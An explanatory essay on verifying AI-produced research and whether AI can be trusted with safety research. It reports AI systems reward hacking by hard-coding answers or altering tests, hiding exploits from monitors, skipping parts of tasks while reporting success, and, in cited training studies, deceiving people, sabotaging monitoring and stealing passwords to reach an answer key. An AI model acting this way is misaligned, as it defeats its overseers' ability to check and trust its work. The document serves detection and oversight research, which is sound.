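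Checking for changed files takes almost no effort and gives direct evidence of tampering. But an agent can hard-code answers without touching the test files, so finding no changes is weak evidence that a result is valid. A change doesn't prove that a result is false either, since Gemini seems to have deleted the files to tidy up after its program had passed.

The AI judge did best overall. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. However, people did not check most of the programs that all three methods had passed, so some exploits may have gone unnoticed. Contest programs are also short, and in ImpossibleBench, AI monitors were much less reliable on large codebases. Gabor and colleagues expect the same of their judges.

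A sensible order is to run the two automatic checks on everything, then have an AI judge read the code and transcript, and have people review only the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. METR and OpenAI used a similar process to check o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on the reasoning from 2,752 queries and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and ten random ones. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about exploits. The arrangement let an outside group check a model without receiving all of its reasoning.

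Training a model directly against such a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to hide exploits instead of avoiding them. METR suggests using the monitor to find an exploit and then fixing the scoring program.

### If the project also trains a model

Training can quickly make a rare exploit common. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. On a hard task, 1% of attempts initially use an exploit that always passes, and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Exploits then make up 9% of the successes, so after one round of training the model uses the exploit in 9% of its attempts. This rises to 50% after the second round and 91% after the third. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the exploit would reach only about 2% after three rounds. Real reinforcement learning changes a model more gradually, but it also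 favours whatever passes most often.

Measurements of real models fit this account. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited 13.9% of tasks, and the other exploited 0.6%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models and found that reasoning training raised exploit rates by an average of 301% on programming tasks and 43% on other tasks. All of those models had trained on mathematics and programming problems.

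In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what the grader would reward and what the user wanted, then set the two in conflict. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training went on.

Learning to reward hack can also lead a model to worse behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that had learned to reward hack in training. According to Rogero, the model became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

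Anthropic ran a larger test the following year, training a large Claude model on 80 tasks it knew were exploitable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulations, the model stole passwords and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no sabotage of research, so the kind of misconduct seems to depend on the training. Developers who check for side effects should include tests with a visible score that the model could raise by misbehaving.

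In the 2025 study's more successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that exploits were allowed. A model that exploits a task with permission is still following instructions, so the training doesn't reward it for disobeying. Developers can also still see which evaluators have flaws. Why this works is not well understood, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misconduct that then reappears in particular contexts. Developers should give this permission only in training, and should still instruct agents doing real research not to use exploits.

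The best time to repair an evaluator is before training starts. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months during training. OpenAI removed their access and fixed the flaws but continued training them, and within days the models had found another way in. A developer who finds that training has rewarded an exploit can fix the flaw and also go back to a version of the model saved before the exploit appeared.

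### What to disclose with the result

A project should publish enough for an outsider to repeat the checks. The entries below are for an imaginary project in which agents looked for a better way to train an image classifier.

| Disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | The method raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.0% over ten random seeds chosen in advance. |
| The model and its instructions | Three copies of one model did the work. The archive gives the model version and every prompt. |
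| The number of attempts | The agents made 412 scored attempts. The team chose the reported method from the best five. |
| Access to data | The agents saw the training data and their scores on 1,000 validation images. They never had access to the 2,000 final test images, which the team used once. |
| The code | The archive contains the final program and every version of the evaluator, with the reason for each change. |
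| The transcripts | The archive contains all commands, outputs and visible reasoning, including those of AI reviewers. |
| Failed and excluded runs | Another 58 runs crashed. The team excluded nine that had copied validation labels, then repaired the evaluator and repeated the search. |
| Human contributions | People chose the problem and the final test. The agents wrote the training code and the first draft of the paper. |
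| Who recomputed the result | A researcher outside the team ran the code from a clean start with five new seeds and got 71.7%. |

If the team did not record the number of attempts, it should enter "unknown" so that readers know they can't estimate how much luck added to the score.

Some material has to stay private, such as patient records or tests the team wants to reuse. Thaman plans to release the benchmark's tasks, logs and detection rules but keep some of the grading code and hidden data behind an access agreement. A project can do the same for a single result by giving the private material to an independent checker and naming the checker in the last row.

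## Judge whether AI can be trusted with safety research

AI companies plan to delegate much of their safety research to AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a future in which AI systems do more and more of the work and human researchers mostly review it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI expected the plan to work because "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". Researchers still disagree about how often that is true.

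### Why safety research is a hard case

People can time a GPU kernel or check a formal proof with a proof assistant, but they can't directly test whether a powerful AI system will behave well after its release without releasing it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains that researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the proxies show about the system itself.

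Bowkis and colleagues at AISI call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criterion of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they agree on which pictures do. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of the work is systematically wrong. If developers train an AI on people's approval of such work, it will keep making the errors people miss.

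Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and it passes ten safety studies. A safe model would pass them all, while an unsafe one would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that this model is unsafe falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, an unsafe model would pass every study. The chance that this model is unsafe is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before, and another hundred studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it. Shared assumptions are more likely if copies of one AI model wrote all the studies.

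Scientists often make such mistakes, and later work usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity. Safety researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes in time, because a company that wrongly concludes a system is safe could release it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it.

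### The argument that checking is easier than discovering

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the company's plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He starts from the modest goal of building an AI that speeds up alignment research, rather than having people solve the whole alignment problem themselves. People can discard any of the AI's work that they can't rigorously evaluate, so an unreliable AI researcher can be useful if the checks are reliable.

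The next premise is that checking usually takes less effort than discovering. Building a better smartphone takes great skill, but most buyers can tell which of two phones is better. A computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution to many mathematical puzzles, even though finding one could take an impractically long time.

Leike's closest comparison to safety research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Even so, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement doesn't show that either committee was right, and AI reviewers have accepted papers about experiments that never took place.

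Leike acknowledges that checking work is not always easier than producing it. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without laboratory equipment, and many poor products are on the market. Checking a program may also be harder than writing it if the reviewer can't safely run it to see what it does.

The plan also needs tests that stay informative while researchers optimise for them. Leike accepts that any measure eventually stops working when researchers optimise for it, but expects some to be useful for a while before better ones are needed. This is reasonable if someone keeps checking that better scores still reflect progress towards the real goal.

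Leike argues that if people can't evaluate alignment research at all, human researchers have the same problem, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else to use the solution. But Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people judging a colleague's paper often have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have no such evidence about an AI, so the same paper needs stricter checks if an AI wrote it.

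### Which safety work already has good tests

In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, updated his case in *Alignment is not solved*, which lists several areas where researchers can measure progress. For example, they can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and test commercial models with automated audits like Petri's.

Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though Anthropic's research on supervising AI focused on them for much of 2025. He remains optimistic partly because alignment researchers can still read and understand the work of an AI about as capable as themselves. He also estimates that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. An AI with poor taste could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

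Repeating an experiment exposes a lucky result but not a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares. A commenter on Leike's post also doubts that people can separate the fuzzy decisions from the rest. An agent writing routine code still decides what to plot and which patterns to report, so a reviewer who checks only the major decisions could miss errors in the minor ones.

### People may not recognise a bad solution

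John Wentworth objects that people who delegate alignment research to AI will know too little to check the results. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, so an expert who wanted the job could hand over something that looked right and hide its faults.

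He gives an example of how an accurate check can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed, and the model answers yes. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager decides to trust the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would normally follow such a question, a possibility nobody had considered, so its answer was no evidence about the plan.

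Wentworth expects real failures to be less obvious than this one. He also argues that trial and error can't correct them, because people don't try to fix a failure they haven't noticed.

Another commenter replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can benefit from experts who know more than they do. That is clearly true of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but everyone already agreed on what a counterexample had to do. Schwartz had no such simple test for Claude's physics calculation and had to rely on his own expertise.

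Under Leike's plan, people discard work they can't evaluate, but this depends on their knowing when they can't. The client in the sketch would have approved such work. Wentworth's remedy is for people to learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. To apply this to a single result, a reader can ask its reviewers to list the ways it could be wrong before they see the AI's own list. Reviewers who can't name any are probably not qualified to approve it.

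### Work that looks better than it is

Greenblatt bases his objection on the apparent-success-seeking he saw on difficult projects. In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, he says AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check.

In one small project, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. The parts missing from such projects were typically the harder ones, which a program could not easily check. When he asks a model directly whether it has followed all the instructions, it usually admits at once that it hasn't. Asking is worthwhile because it takes little effort, but a "yes" is weak evidence that the model did follow them, since AISI found that models don't reliably admit to cheating.

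Leike cites Opus 4.5's results in automated audits as evidence of rapid progress in alignment, while Greenblatt calls the same model "pretty misaligned" on the basis of his own projects. Both can be right, because the audits test how a model behaves in invented scenarios, such as an imminent shutdown, while Greenblatt looked at whether it reported honestly on long, unusual tasks. His use of the model was far from typical, but those tasks resemble safety research more closely than most commercial work does, so his experience is relevant to whether AI can do that research.

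Greenblatt expects apparent-success-seeking to hold back safety research more than other AI research. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix problems that customers notice, but less reason to fix errors in work that hardly anyone can judge. If AI is less useful for safety than for building more capable systems, safety researchers will need a more capable and therefore more dangerous model to get the same amount of help.

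He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will greatly diminish by April 2027, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it will almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard to check as his current ones and about as close to the limit of what AI can do at the time. He is more confident that models will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling their work.

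Greenblatt doesn't extend this optimism to research where experts often disagree and checking may take almost as much effort as doing the work. If AI coding agents become scrupulously honest by April 2027, that will be good news for safety experiments, but weaker evidence that AI can be trusted to judge whether a new system is safe.

### Separate what experiments can test from what they can't

Carlsmith takes a position between Leike's and Wentworth's. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

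| Carlsmith's term | An example in safety research | What people can use to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Number go up | Lower a model's rate of cheating on a benchmark | A measurement |
| Normal science | Find out why a training method works on one model and fails on another | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics |
| Conceptual research | Decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe | Thought and argument |

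Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it still counts as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating this kind of work to AI, because scientists have a good record of judging it and AI experiments are quick to run. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, because people have a much weaker record of settling questions in philosophy or predicting the distant future.

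He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using that automation to find out how far people can trust AI with the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade. If its skill carries over, that is some evidence that it will also carry over to problems they can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such evidence is enough. Researchers would need a reliable theory of when skills carry over, or a better way to grade the problems they can't grade now.

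A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay thinks safety research has a lasting disadvantage. Companies can eventually judge capabilities work by objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from most failures, but judgements about alignment depend on fallible people, who may get only one attempt. Carlsmith agrees that the stakes differ. A failed training run wastes time and money, but the company can try again, whereas an error in the argument for releasing a system might be impossible to undo.

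### Did the training remove deception?

Suppose an AI agent reports that it has found a training method that removes deception. Chen and colleagues provide a similar real case. Their agents' best method closed about 85% of the gap to a perfect score on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. But in the Petri audit, the score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the possible improvement.

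The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Petri scores the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation. Together with the gain on the withheld benchmark, the percentages support the claim that the training reduced deception in small models, but not the claim that it eliminated deception.

One of the agents' methods shows why the benchmark score can't settle the question. The method records the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then trains the model to give the same answer when a prompt pressures it to say something else. The model might learn to be honest, or it might only learn to resist that kind of pressure, in which case it could still mislead people in other ways, such as by leaving a failed test out of a report on its own work.

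A lower score could have several causes, and each needs a different test:

| What the training may have done | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| Made the model more honest in general | It also deceives less in new kinds of task, including reports on its own work |
| Taught it to resist one form of pressure | The improvement disappears when the pressure takes another form |
| Taught it to recognise tests | It deceives more in realistic tasks that don't look like tests |
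| Made it refuse or answer vaguely | It answers fewer harmless questions |
| Made it forget the facts it used to lie about | It gets the same facts wrong when nobody is pressuring it |
| Taught it to hide deception from the grader | A measure that played no part in training still finds deception |

Anthropic has some evidence on the third possibility from its work on Opus 4.5. Leike reports that the company removed a dataset that had made the model much more aware of being tested. The finished model was less aware of tests and behaved better. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, it would probably have behaved worse.

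The last possibility is also realistic. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its visible reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking but did not remove it. If a method uses a deception detector during training, researchers should therefore test the method with a different detector afterwards.

Showing that deception has been "removed" also takes many tests. Chen and colleagues ran 100 audits on each method they compared in detail. Even if none of the 100 had found deception, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 audits with no deception, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the audits.

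Most of this fits Leike's plan, since agents can propose methods and run the tests while people decide which tests count. Wentworth's objection applies to the table itself, which lists only explanations that someone has thought of. Chen and colleagues already knew to check whether models refused too much, so they could reject methods that caused this problem. Greenblatt's experience is a reason not to let the agent that invented a method choose its tests or write the only account of them.

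Even a method that passed every test would not answer Carlsmith's conceptual question. Someone would still have to decide whether a small model's honesty during an audit is good evidence that a much more capable model, with more to gain from lying, would also be honest.

### Test whether people can catch the errors

Researchers can also test the disagreement between Leike and Wentworth directly. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who couldn't evaluate string theory well by themselves to try to reach a recent string theory result with the help of an AI that has never seen it. Specialists would already know the right answer, so they could check what the physicists came up with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harsher test, in which one AI hides errors in a collection of papers and people try to find them with help from a second AI.

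If Leike is right, people with good tools should reject most of the flawed work, including work they could not have produced themselves, whereas if Wentworth is right, they will often accept it confidently. The researchers should therefore record people's confidence as well as their verdicts. Reviewers who miss an error but say they are unsure can ask for more evidence or discard the result, as Leike's plan requires, while those who are confident would let it through.
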